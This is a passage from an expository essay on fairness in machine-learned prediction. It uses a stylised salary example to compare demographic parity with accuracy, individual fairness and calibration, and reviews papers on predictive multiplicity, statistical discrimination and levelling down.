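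An unconstrained classifier reproduced 96% of the hiring decisions but hired women at 26% of the rate for men. Lipton and colleagues then applied a method that uses candidates' sex during training to equalise the hiring rates, but not as an input to the finished classifier. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, and accuracy fell to 74%.

The classifier did this by rewarding long hair, its only clue to a candidate's sex apart from experience. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

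Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in real applications. They used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university, which had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, and simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other information in the files predicted an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance. The same fairness method still moved 43 applicants in the test half from admission to rejection, including five women whose files resembled those of typical male applicants.

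These results differ from the salary example in that an employer who may consider sex can hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men at equal rates, without considering hair. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds for each group are at least as accurate as any rule that achieves the same selection rates without using the protected attribute. In the admissions data, separate thresholds brought women's admission rate to nearly 100% of men's, while the other method could not get beyond 77.6%. The thresholds lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with that method. On four of five public datasets, thresholds achieved approximately equal rates at the same accuracy as the other method. However, their legality is disputed.

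In the salary example, the employer already knows each candidate's age group, but this does not help to rank the seniors. A separate rule for each group avoids arbitrary rankings only if there is a sensible ranking to preserve.

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, reach a similar conclusion about numerical predictions. They construct rules that satisfy parity without using the protected attribute, and find that the rules must in effect "guess" which group a person belongs to. People who resemble members of the other group then get unsuitable predictions, and Chzhen and Schreuder advise against using such rules in practice. They also note that guessing is unnecessary if the features have the same distribution in both groups, because any rule based on those features alone then satisfies parity. College grades meet this condition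 in the salary example, so the published rule does not need to guess anyone's age.

### Different training runs, different people

In practice, arbitrariness comes more often from chance in training than from an employer's choice between a grade rule and a reversed-grade rule. A program that trains a classifier typically starts from a random seed, a number that determines its random choices. Two seeds can produce classifiers that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity.

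In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested whether fairness methods make a person's score vary more with the random seed. They trained ten versions of a classifier that differed only in the seed, applied a fairness method to each, and measured how much each person's score varied across the ten. The fairness criterion was equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups, so the results are not direct evidence about statistical parity.

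When predicting students' performance, the original ten classifiers mostly agreed. After the fairness method was applied, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. In another test, Long and colleagues used 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam, with race as the protected attribute. The fairness violation fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the three methods they tried, scores became much less consistent for the half of the students whose scores varied most. This problem is not inevitable, since the third method produced classifiers that agreed on 90% of the students.

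Long and colleagues also describe a simple case in which a fairness constraint creates a choice. Without the constraint, one threshold is the most accurate. That threshold violates the fairness limit, and two others tie for the most accurate within it. The choice between those two changes the outcome for people who fall between them. The salary example is similar, since the best predictor is unique only without the parity constraint.

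To reduce the arbitrariness, Long and colleagues average the scores of many classifiers. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 classifiers were about as consistent as the original classifiers, and remained fair in the experiments. Long and colleagues could not prove that averaging always preserves fairness, and in the salary example it does not. Averaging the grade rule and the reversed-grade rule gives every senior 1/2, which removes the arbitrariness but also removes the variation in seniors' pay that parity requires.

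Later studies have found similar effects, though not in every case. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports that disagreement between models increased after an adjustment to make accuracy equal across groups. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) compares classifiers that different fairness methods corrected equally well, and finds that even with a single method, which people are affected can vary between training runs. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of this research, cites evidence that fairness constraints can increase disagreement, but also studies in which averaging reduced it without making the models less fair.

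The effect can also be small. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines sets of simple scoring rules for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. The rules in each set used different scoring systems but had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. For nearly 70% of the people, all the rules made the same prediction. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off, where a small change in the score reverses the decision. They are in much the same position as the 40 borderline applicants. The number of people in this position limits how much can depend on an arbitrary choice, and in the salary example it includes every senior.

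## Equal skill, unequal information

In the salary example, skill has the same distribution among juniors and seniors, so a perfect predictor would satisfy parity. Parity conflicts with accuracy only because the employer's evidence, a college grade, is informative about juniors but not about seniors. The usual explanation for such a conflict is that the groups differ in the outcome. For example, if 90% of one group of borrowers repay their loans and 70% of another do, a perfect predictor violates parity because it predicts repayment at those same rates.

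### When parity costs nothing

Rychener and colleagues prove that parity and accuracy can be compatible for yes/no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays (Proposition 2.2). Each person has some probability of success given all their features. If these probabilities have the same distribution in both groups, at least one of the most accurate predictors satisfies parity.

The most accurate yes/no prediction is yes for anyone whose probability of a positive outcome is above 1/2 and no for anyone below, whatever their group. If the same share of each group is above 1/2, the same share gets a yes. People at exactly 1/2 can get either answer without affecting accuracy, so some equally accurate predictors may violate parity.

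The result extends to numerical outcomes if the conditional distribution of the outcome, given the features, is independent of the protected attribute. The salary example does not meet this condition, because a junior's file determines their skill exactly, while a senior's skill could still be anything between 0 and 1. Squared error allows a simpler test, since the unconstrained predictor is the expected skill. Requiring parity then does not increase the error exactly when expected skill has the same distribution in both groups.

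The estimated probability of success can have the same distribution in both groups when skill does not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose everyone in one group succeeds, everyone in the other fails, and the employer has no information that helps predict who will succeed. The best predictor then gives everyone the same probability of success, so it satisfies parity because the employer lacks information.

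### Equal success rates, unequal selection rates

Rychener and colleagues also give an example of the opposite kind (Example 2.4), in which the groups succeed equally often but the best predictor treats them very differently. They leave the feature abstract, so suppose it is a certificate that a fifth of each group holds. With 100 people per group, the numbers who would succeed are:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
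|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Without certificate | 32 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The most accurate rule selects everyone with a better than even chance of succeeding. These are the 20 people with certificates in group 1 and the 80 people without them in group 0. The rule therefore selects 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0, although half of each group would succeed and certificates are equally common in both.

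This rule makes 76 wrong decisions out of 200. Under parity, the rule with the fewest expected wrong decisions, 82, selects 20% of each group. This again requires a lottery, to pick 20 of the 80 people without certificates in group 0. Without a lottery, the best rule under parity selects the certificate holders in both groups and makes 92 wrong decisions, because it picks the least promising people in group 0.

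### Fair labels and unfair predictions

In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) study how a predictor can create a gap between groups that is absent from the labels, which are the outcomes in the training data. Their measure, introduced total variation, is the size of the gap between the groups' average predictions minus the size of the gap between their average outcomes. In the certificate example, it is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

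One cause is that the predictions must be yes or no. Ashurst and colleagues describe a hiring test that 51% of applicants with maths degrees and 49% of those with statistics degrees pass. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and for women the shares are reversed. The pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. But the most accurate yes/no rule predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, so the gap between their predicted pass rates is 0.6. A predictor that minimises squared error would give each applicant a score of 0.51 or 0.49, and the gap between men's and women's average scores would stay at 0.012.

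Using squared error does not always prevent the problem. In another of the paper's examples, men and women pass a final music test at the same rate, but a tenth of the most musical women and none of the most musical men fail an earlier test. A predictor that uses only the earlier result gives women predictions that are 0.04 lower on average. If it also uses each person's sex, it can correct for the earlier test, and the gap disappears. The correction raises the prediction for women who failed the earlier test from about 0.10 to 0.14 and slightly lowers it for women who passed.

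Ashurst and colleagues prove that under squared error, including the protected attribute always removes any incentive to widen the gap between group averages, because the average of the expected outcomes in a group is the group's average outcome. They warn that this guarantee doesn't extend to individuals. It doesn't extend to whole distributions either. In the salary example, the introduced total variation is zero, yet the unconstrained predictor violates parity because the two groups' predictions differ in spread.

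### Less information, less spread

The spread of the best predictions depends on how much the predictor knows. For the unconstrained predictor:

variance of outcomes = variance of predictions + prediction error

In the hospital example, the nurse's discovery reduced the error from 4.67 to 0.17 and raised the variance of the predictions from 0 to 4.5, so the sum of the two stayed at 4.67.

So if skill varies equally in two groups, predictions vary less for the group the employer knows less about. In the extreme case of juniors and seniors, the variance of skill is 1/12 in both groups, but all of it is in the predictions for juniors and in the errors for seniors.

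A model with normal distributions covers the cases in between. In this model, skill has the same normal distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The employer sees a test score, which equals skill plus a normally distributed random error that tends to be larger in one group. The best prediction of skill is the score multiplied by the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill.

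Let a be the standard deviation of the predictions in the well-measured group and b the standard deviation in the poorly measured group. The reliabilities are then a² and b². If p is the well-measured group's share of the candidates, averaging the groups percentile by percentile gives everyone predictions with a standard deviation of pa + (1 − p)b. Someone z standard deviations above the mean has an unconstrained prediction of az in one group and bz in the other. The average of z² is 1, so the formula for the price of parity becomes:

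price of parity = p(1 − p)(a − b)²

Parity also stretches the differences within the poorly measured group. It multiplies them by:

(pa + (1 − p)b) / b

For example, if a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and the groups are of equal size, the common standard deviation is 0.5. Differences between predictions within the poorly measured group therefore become 2.5 times as large, so two members whose expected skill differs by 0.2 receive predictions that differ by 0.5. Within the well-measured group, differences shrink to 62.5% of their former size.

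The predictions for the poorly measured group now have a squared error of 1.05, higher than the error of 1 from predicting the group's mean for everyone. This happens whenever the stretching factor is above 2.

In the next table, a stays at 0.8 and p at 1/2 while the second group's test becomes less and less informative. The last column gives the probability that, of two people in that group, the one with the higher prediction is also the more skilled.

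| b | Stretching factor | Price of parity | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 79.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 63.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 56.4% |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 0.14 | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 40.5 | 0.16 | 50.3% |

As b approaches 0, the factor grows without limit and the ranking approaches random order, but the spread of pay under parity hardly falls. The limit is the lottery in the salary example. An employer that knows nothing about seniors' skill may be unrealistic, but one that knows very little would produce almost the same result.

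The factor also depends on the relative size of the groups. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, it is 3.7 if nine in ten candidates belong to the well-measured group, and 1.3 if one in ten does.

### Phelps, Aigner and Cain

Since the 1970s, economists have studied unequal information about equally able groups as a form of statistical discrimination. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, use that term for cases where a decision-maker uses an observable characteristic as a proxy for a relevant one they can't observe. This discrimination doesn't require hostility towards the group.

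*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) models employers who have no preference about whom they work with but must rely on a fallible test. They predict each applicant's ability as a weighted average of the applicant's score and the group's mean, giving the score more weight the more reliable it is. The paper deals mainly with employers who believe that black and white applicants differ in average ability or in how much their ability varies. It also briefly considers a test that measures white applicants with less error. If the score therefore gets more weight for white applicants, those with high scores get higher predictions than black applicants with the same scores, and those with low scores get lower ones. Juniors and seniors are the extreme case of this pattern, since predicted skill rises one for one with a junior's grade and not at all with a senior's.

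Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, denied that this was economic discrimination. They defined discrimination against a group as average pay out of proportion to the group's average productivity. Employers in the model pay all workers their expected productivity, and groups with the same average ability receive the same average pay. Aigner and Cain thought Phelps must be defining discrimination as different pay for the same test score, and objected that a score matters only as evidence of productivity. They argued that a law requiring equal pay for equal scores would not improve the overall position of black workers, because gains at one end of the scale would cancel losses at the other.

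They did accept that individuals lose out, because workers of the same ability receive different pay whenever the test is imperfect. They called this individual discrimination and considered it inevitable. Phelps had put more emphasis on the harm: "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the salary example. Under Aigner and Cain's definition, neither predictor discriminates against seniors as a group, since seniors' average pay and average skill are both 1/2 under both predictors. The second definition, equal pay for equal scores, favours the published parity rule, which ignores age. The reversed-grade rule also satisfies parity but would fail the second definition.

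### How the averages come apart

Equal average pay depends on assumptions that often fail. Aigner and Cain considered employers who dislike risk and pay workers less when their ability is uncertain. If the employer in the salary example deducted k times the variance of a candidate's skill given their file, juniors would lose nothing and seniors would lose k/12. Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect was large, because Black workers earned perhaps 10% to 30% less than white workers with the same schooling, which seemed too much for risk aversion to explain. They also argued that the employers least worried about risk would bid up the wages of underpaid workers.

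How well employers can measure workers' skills may also affect how much workers invest in them. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz (1983) in which workers choose how much to invest in their skills before looking for a job. The return on that investment is proportional to the test's reliability. With the reliabilities from the bell-shaped example, 0.64 and 0.04, the well-measured group would invest 16 times as much, and the groups would no longer be equally skilled.

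Parity would reduce this difference. It lowers the reward for an extra point on the test from 0.64 to 0.4 in the well-measured group and raises it from 0.04 to 0.1 in the other, so the ratio falls from 16 to 4. This is an argument for parity when the test has at least some value for both groups, but it does not apply to the salary example. Seniors there gain nothing from additional experience under either predictor, because the parity rule bases their salary on a grade they got decades ago.

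Economists disagree about how far unequal information can explain the real pay gap. Aigner and Cain thought that statistical theories probably did not account for most labour market discrimination. Lang and Lehmann conclude that differences in how well employers can observe productivity can explain the pattern and size of racial wage gaps, but that models based on these differences do not address employment and unemployment.

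### Choosing only the best candidates

Unequal information has its largest effects when an employer hires some candidates and rejects the rest. Aigner and Cain illustrate this with a test that, as in the salary example, is perfectly reliable for white workers and completely unreliable for black workers. If the minimum wage equals the average worker's productivity and hiring mistakes are costly, employers hire half of the white workers and none of the black workers.

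The direction of the effect depends on the cut-off. In the salary example, an employer that hired only people with predictions above 0.51 would take 49% of juniors and no seniors. With a cut-off of 0.49, it would take 51% of juniors and every senior. When jobs are scarce, the well-measured group has the advantage. Fang and Moro report Cornell and Welch's (1996) result that, as the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that members of the well-measured group get all the jobs approaches 1.

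This assumes that employers know how unreliable the test is. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) compares such an employer with one that ignores the groups and picks the highest raw scores. The noisier group has more extreme scores, so when fewer than half of the candidates can be selected, the employer that ignores groups takes too many people from it. The best possible selector takes fewer people from the noisier group than from the other.

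These are the results for the bell-shaped example when the employer selects 10% of all candidates. Average skill is measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| Selection rule | Well-measured group selected | Poorly measured group selected | Average skill of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 0.04% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Parity | 10% | 10% | 0.88 |
| Highest expected skill | 20% | 0.04% | 1.12 |

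Emelianov and colleagues prove that parity selects a more able group than the rule based on raw scores, unless the employer selects exactly half of the candidates, in which case the two rules coincide. Whether parity makes selection worse therefore depends on which rule the employer would otherwise use. In the salary example, the employer already knows precisely how little a senior's grade is worth, and no rule can do better than one that uses this knowledge.

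*Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) adds candidates who choose how much effort to put in. The unequal treatment disappears in that model too if the groups have the same noise and the same cost of effort.

### Measuring experience

If seniors are hard to tell apart because the employer doesn't know their experience, the obvious remedy is to record it. With S in the file, the unconstrained prediction equals a junior's grade or a senior's experience. The predictor makes no errors, and its predictions are uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so parity holds without a constraint or a lottery.

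Partial information also helps. If a better test raises b from 0.2 to 0.5 in the bell-shaped example, the overall error under parity falls from 0.75 to about 0.58, below the 0.66 that the unconstrained predictor had with the old test. The stretching factor falls from 2.5 to 1.3. The employer could also equalise the information by ignoring juniors' grades, but that leads to the constant predictor and doesn't make predictions more accurate for anyone.

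In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argue for improving the data rather than constraining the predictor. They define discrimination as a difference in prediction error between groups, not a violation of parity. They divide each group's error into three parts: error from a model too simple to fit the group, error from chance variation in the training sample, and noise, the error that even the best predictor would make with the available features. They prove that if the noise differs between groups, the only ways to equalise the errors are to obtain more information or to make the predictions worse than necessary.

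In the salary example, the noise is 0 for juniors and 1/12 for seniors. Imposing parity does not reliably narrow that difference. Under the parity predictor, the gap between the groups' errors is p/6, which is still 1/12 when the groups are equal in size and is larger when juniors are the majority.

Chen and colleagues looked for groups that the available features describe badly. Using census records of 32,561 people, they predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of the women who earned that much but only 15.7% of the men. In all other occupations the figures were closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the census variables may explain less of the variation in pay among female managers, and that finer job categories could help. In hospital records of 25,879 intensive care patients, the error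 in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across five ethnic groups.

More records can also help. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of people in the income training data from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap between men and women in missed high earners fell by 40%. But more records would not help the seniors in the salary example, because their grades are unrelated to their skills. The employer needs a new column in the data. The three case studies by Chen and colleagues identified where to look for new columns but did not test how much they would help.

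*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proposes a similar remedy for groups that differ in their average outcome. Under uncertainty, creditworthy members of the lower-average group tend to have a smaller chance of getting a loan. Reich shows that lenders can avoid unequal error rates only by approving more people from that group or by predicting its members' outcomes more accurately. The second strategy, "affirmative information", means collecting more data about the group.

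The main objection is that new variables are expensive to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend estimating the variables' value before collecting them on a large scale. Aigner and Cain expected the market to produce better tests, such as tests in foreign workers' native languages, because a large pay penalty for poorly measured workers should create demand for them. The salary example shows why an employer might not invest in better measurement. If it hires everyone and pays them their expected skill, seniors' average pay and average value are both 1/2, whether or not it measures their experience. Measuring it would raise pay for the most experienced seniors and lower it for the least experienced.

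Some information doesn't exist when the employer needs it. For example, a person's performance in a job may depend on an illness or a change of manager two years later. Even where a test is possible, it may take years to develop, and the employer has to set salaries in the meantime.

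## Standards by which the unconstrained predictor is fairer

When seniors' experience is unknown, the unconstrained predictor seems fairer to Rychener and colleagues because it gives all seniors the same pay. Computer scientists have turned that idea into a formal standard. The unconstrained predictor is also more accurate and better calibrated, and it less often gives a less skilled person higher pay than a more skilled one. Each of these standards has serious critics. The calculations again assume equal numbers of juniors and seniors.

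### Like pay for indistinguishable candidates

Two candidates are indistinguishable if they have the same expected skill given the employer's evidence. All seniors are indistinguishable from one another and from a junior with a grade of 0.5. The unconstrained predictor sets each candidate's pay equal to their expected skill, so indistinguishable candidates always earn the same. Under the parity predictor, they may earn different amounts because seniors' pay depends on their grades.

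Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a more general standard, individual fairness, which also covers people who are similar but not identical. It starts from a metric, d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand. A rule is individually fair if the difference in how it treats two people is never larger than the distance between them. For salaries, this means:

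|first candidate's pay − second candidate's pay| ≤ d(first, second)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues allow rules that use chance, so their version compares the two people's probabilities of each outcome.

The verdict depends on the metric:

| Distance between two candidates | Unconstrained predictor | Parity predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected skill | Passes | Fails: two seniors at distance 0 can earn 0.7 and 0.3 |
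| Difference in grade | Fails: a junior and a senior with grades of 0.9 earn 0.9 and 0.5 | Passes: pay differs by half the difference in grade |
| Difference in actual skill | Fails: a junior and a senior with skills of 0.9 earn 0.9 and 0.5 | Fails: the same junior earns 0.7, the senior anything from 0.25 to 0.75 |

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than the employer choosing it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Ideally it captures who is truly similar, which here would mean similar in actual skill. But the employer could satisfy that metric only by paying everyone the same. Seniors with equal skill have different grades, so a senior's grade could not affect their pay, and the employer knows nothing else that tells seniors apart. All seniors would therefore earn the same amount, and every junior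 would earn that amount too, because for any junior there are seniors with the same skill.

When the truth is unavailable, Dwork and colleagues would use the best approximation that society can agree on. Expected skill is the obvious candidate in this example. The grade is hard to defend as a measure of similarity between seniors because it is unrelated to their skill, though people who think pay should be blind to age may still prefer it. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the metric is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

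### Parity and equal pay for seniors

An employer that satisfies parity can pay all seniors the same only by paying everyone the same. Suppose every senior earns v. Parity requires pay to have the same distribution among juniors, so every junior also earns v, except possibly a set of juniors with probability zero. The most accurate choice of v is 1/2, which gives the constant predictor.

Dwork and colleagues describe a similar collapse in advertising. A lender shows a good loan offer to people with high credit scores and a worse one to people with low scores. Nearly all members of a protected group have low scores. Parity requires the lender to show the group the good offer as often as it shows it to everyone else, and individual fairness requires it to treat other people with low scores the same way. The lender therefore has to show everyone the same offer, or the same random mix of the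 two.

The proof assumes that a fixed formula sets pay. If each senior's salary is instead a random draw from the same range, all seniors have the same chances, and Dwork and colleagues' definition counts them as treated alike. A senior and a junior with a grade of 0.5 still have the same expected skill but different prospects, because the junior gets 0.5 for certain. In *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) point out that enough random noise can reconcile parity with individual fairness by making qualifications irrelevant, a result they consider arguably unfair.

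### How far individual fairness allows groups to differ

Dwork and colleagues also worked out how badly an individually fair rule can violate parity. They used the earthmover distance, which is the simplest Wasserstein distance, applied here to people instead of predictions. If each group is pictured as a heap of earth spread along the scale of the metric, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel to turn one heap into the other.

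If no two people are more than 1 apart, the theorem is exact for yes/no decisions, meaning the largest possible gap between two groups' selection rates under an individually fair rule equals the earthmover distance between the groups. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference in their expected skill. Juniors' expected skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every senior's is 0.5, so the earthmover distance is the average difference between a junior's expected skill and 0.5, which is 1/4. An employer that hires people with individually fair probabilities can therefore hire juniors and seniors at rates that differ by up to 25 percentage points.

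For salaries, the same limit of 1/4 applies to the gap in average pay. It does not apply to the Kolmogorov distance, which is 0.5 under the unconstrained predictor even though that gap is zero. When the grade is the metric, the two groups have the same distribution and the earthmover distance is 0, so every individually fair rule satisfies parity.

### Three ways to satisfy parity badly

Dwork and colleagues did not think parity was enough to make a rule fair, and gave three examples of unfair rules that satisfy it.

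In one example, the most talented members of a minority study science and engineering and the less talented study finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organisation that doesn't know this looks for talent among finance students in both groups. It can choose the same share of each group and still select the less talented members of the minority. The published parity predictor makes a milder version of this mistake, because it rewards seniors for a trait that indicates skill only in juniors.

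In another case, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their failure. The same effect can arise in the salary example without anyone intending it. Under the parity predictor, juniors who earn more than 0.6 have an average skill of 0.85, while seniors who earn more than 0.6 average only 0.5. A manager who looked only at the well-paid staff might conclude that older people were overrated.

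In the remaining example, an advertisement is shown to equal shares of two groups, but in one group only to people who are likely to want the product, and in the other only to people who are not. Statistical parity between the groups therefore does not guarantee parity between their members who are likely to want the product.

Xu and Strohmer reply that choosing the most accurate rule under parity partly solves the first two problems, because it forces the designer to select carefully within every group. This is a good answer when the designer has information to base the selection on, but it fails in the salary example, where every ordering of the seniors is equally accurate.

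### A compromise that leads to a lottery

Individual fairness has its own weakness, which Dwork and colleagues illustrate with the lender. Suppose the protected group is a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting one that drives away everyone with a low score. It would lose 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else, without treating similar people differently.

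For such cases, they propose a compromise that they call "fair affirmative action". It keeps parity, and it keeps similar treatment within each group, but relaxes it between groups. The method has two steps:

1. Match each member of the protected group with a random mix of people from the other group. Similar people get similar mixes, the matches are as close as possible, and together they cover the other group evenly.
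2. Choose the best rule for the other group, counting its errors on the matched people as well. Each protected person then gets the treatment of someone drawn from their mix.

In the salary example, this compromise is designed to protect individuals but produces the parity predictor, which sets seniors' pay by lottery. All seniors are at distance 0 from one another, so they must all be matched with the same mix of juniors, and only an even mix of all juniors covers the juniors evenly. Each senior therefore gets the salary of a randomly drawn junior. Juniors with a given grade get the same salary as the seniors matched with them, and the best choice is the weighted average of the two groups' expected skills, which is what those juniors earn under the parity predictor.

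Dwork and colleagues also discuss changing the metric. If unequal access to resources has kept a group from reaching its potential, its strongest members may be more similar to the strongest members of the other group than they are under the original metric. Xu and Strohmer call this relative similarity, which compares people's positions within their own groups, and contrast it with absolute similarity, which compares their positions in the whole population.

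They prove that if the unconstrained predictions violate parity, then under mild assumptions the most accurate parity rule violates individual fairness, even if the designer loosens the Lipschitz condition by multiplying d by a constant. The parity rule has to give different predictions to people in different groups who had the same unconstrained prediction. For such people d is zero, so multiplying it by a constant changes nothing. For example, in the bell-shaped model from the previous section with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, parity gives a prediction of 0.125 to someone in the well-measured group with an expected skill of 0.2, and 0.5 to someone in the poorly measured group with the same expected skill.

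Someone who believes in relative similarity can defend that result. The first person is slightly above average in a group the employer can measure well, while the second has an excellent score in a group it measures badly. That defence doesn't work for seniors in the salary example, because they have no positions within their group to respect.

### What individual fairness fails to rule out

Räz (2023) argues in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that individual fairness is much weaker than it looks. The condition limits only how far apart two people's results may be, so a designer can compress or reverse part of the scale without violating it.

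Suppose the employer pays each candidate the amount by which their expected skill exceeds 0.5, and pays nothing to anyone at or below 0.5. No two salaries differ by more than the candidates' expected skills do, so the rule is individually fair. But all seniors earn nothing, while juniors earn 0.125 on average. The employer could also pay everyone the distance between their expected skill and 0.5, so that a junior with a skill of 0 earns as much as one with a skill of 1. This rule is also individually fair, and seniors still earn nothing, but the juniors' average rises to 0.25, the most that the earthmover theorem allows.

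Some metrics also make the standard trivial. If the employer considers people completely different whenever their files differ at all, and no two files are identical, then any set of salaries between 0 and 1 is individually fair.

Räz examines a version that removes the choice, "absolute individual fairness", which requires that people with the same distribution of true outcomes get the same distribution of predictions. Every senior's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so all seniors must get the same treatment. The unconstrained predictor passes this test and the parity predictor fails it. But the test does not compare seniors with juniors, because no junior's skill is uncertain, so an employer would pass even if it paid juniors amounts equal to their grades and paid seniors nothing.

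The best reply is that treating similar people alike is a minimum requirement, so a rule that fails it has a defect even if many bad rules pass. This counts against the parity predictor but doesn't show that the unconstrained predictor is fair. Räz recommends combining individual fairness with group criteria and, in some settings, with a requirement to keep people in the right order.

### Accuracy for each group

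A candidate might ask only that the employer judge them as accurately as it can, whether or not others get similar treatment. By this standard, the unconstrained predictor is as good as any rule could be for both groups at once. Requiring parity adds 0.021 to each group's average squared error.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many fairness methods make some people worse off without helping anyone else. They call this "levelling down", a term from debates about equality in moral philosophy.

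Their main illustration is an imaginary program that predicts patients' risk of lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The designers can first reclassify as high risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further changes would cause too many false alarms, the designers can still close any remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This makes the program miss more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patient.

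This follows from looking for the most accurate rule that makes two numbers equal. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups include people with such predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both cases the code narrowed the gap partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. They complain that researchers usually report only the size of the gap, which makes it impossible to see who gained and who lost.

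In the salary example, the constant predictor is the clearest case of levelling down, since it equalises the groups' errors only by discarding the juniors' grades. More strangely, the parity predictor reduces accuracy without making it more equal between the groups, and makes only the distribution of pay more equal.

One egalitarian answer to the levelling-down objection is to accept that levelling down makes things better in at least one respect. Strict egalitarians give this answer because they value equality for its own sake. Abolishing public housing, for instance, would end any inequality in who gets it. Most people find this answer hard to believe, and an example by the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen makes it harder. A lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than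 for one to.

Mittelstadt and colleagues note that strict egalitarians are rare. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who care about both equality and welfare and can say that a sinking lifeboat is more equal but much worse overall. A pluralist could support the parity predictor if equal distributions of pay were worth an extra error of 0.021. Christiano and Braynen instead build welfare into the principle of equality itself, so that equal states in which everyone is better off rank higher. Equality can also be valuable for its effects, for example if it reduces stigma or envy. To use that defence, an employer would need evidence that seniors feel less stigmatised when their pay varies as much as juniors' pay does.

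A more basic objection is that accuracy does not always benefit the person being judged. Missing a cancer harms the patient, but a senior with a skill of 0.2 who earns 0.7 has no reason to complain about the employer's mistake. If pay is what matters to people, parity makes neither group worse off, because average pay stays at 0.5 for both juniors and seniors. The lowest salary rises from 0 to 0.25.

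Supporters of the accuracy standard can reply that fairness concerns what people deserve as well as what they want. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish comparative justice, which concerns how people fare relative to others, from non-comparative justice, under which a person suffers an injustice by not getting what they deserve. If people deserve to earn what their skill is worth, overpaying one senior does not make up for underpaying another. The unconstrained predictor underpays no one by more than 0.5, whereas the parity predictor can underpay a highly skilled senior with a poor grade by almost 0.75.

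This reply is only as strong as the claim about desert, which an employer that pays for predicted skill already partly accepts. Seniors also still get worse predictions than juniors under either rule. Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather "level up" by requiring a minimum standard for every group. With the information in the salary example, no rule can bring the seniors' error below 0.083, so a stricter minimum would require the employer to collect better data.

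### Calibration within groups

A predictor is calibrated within groups if, in each group, people given a prediction v have an average skill of v. The unconstrained predictor is calibrated in this sense. For example, juniors with a prediction of 0.7 have a skill of 0.7, and seniors, who all have a prediction of 0.5, have an average skill of 0.5.

Under the parity predictor, the same prediction corresponds to very different levels of skill:

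| Prediction under parity | Average skill, juniors | Average skill, seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Pooling the groups cancels the differences. Half of the people with a prediction of 0.7 are juniors with a skill of 0.9 and half are seniors with an average skill of 0.5, so their average skill is 0.7. An auditor who did not know anyone's age would find the parity predictor perfectly calibrated.

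A predictor that satisfies parity can be calibrated for seniors only if it predicts 1/2 for everyone. The employer has no information about seniors' skill, so the seniors who receive any given prediction have an average skill of 1/2. Calibration therefore requires a prediction of 1/2 for every senior, and parity then requires the same prediction for every junior.

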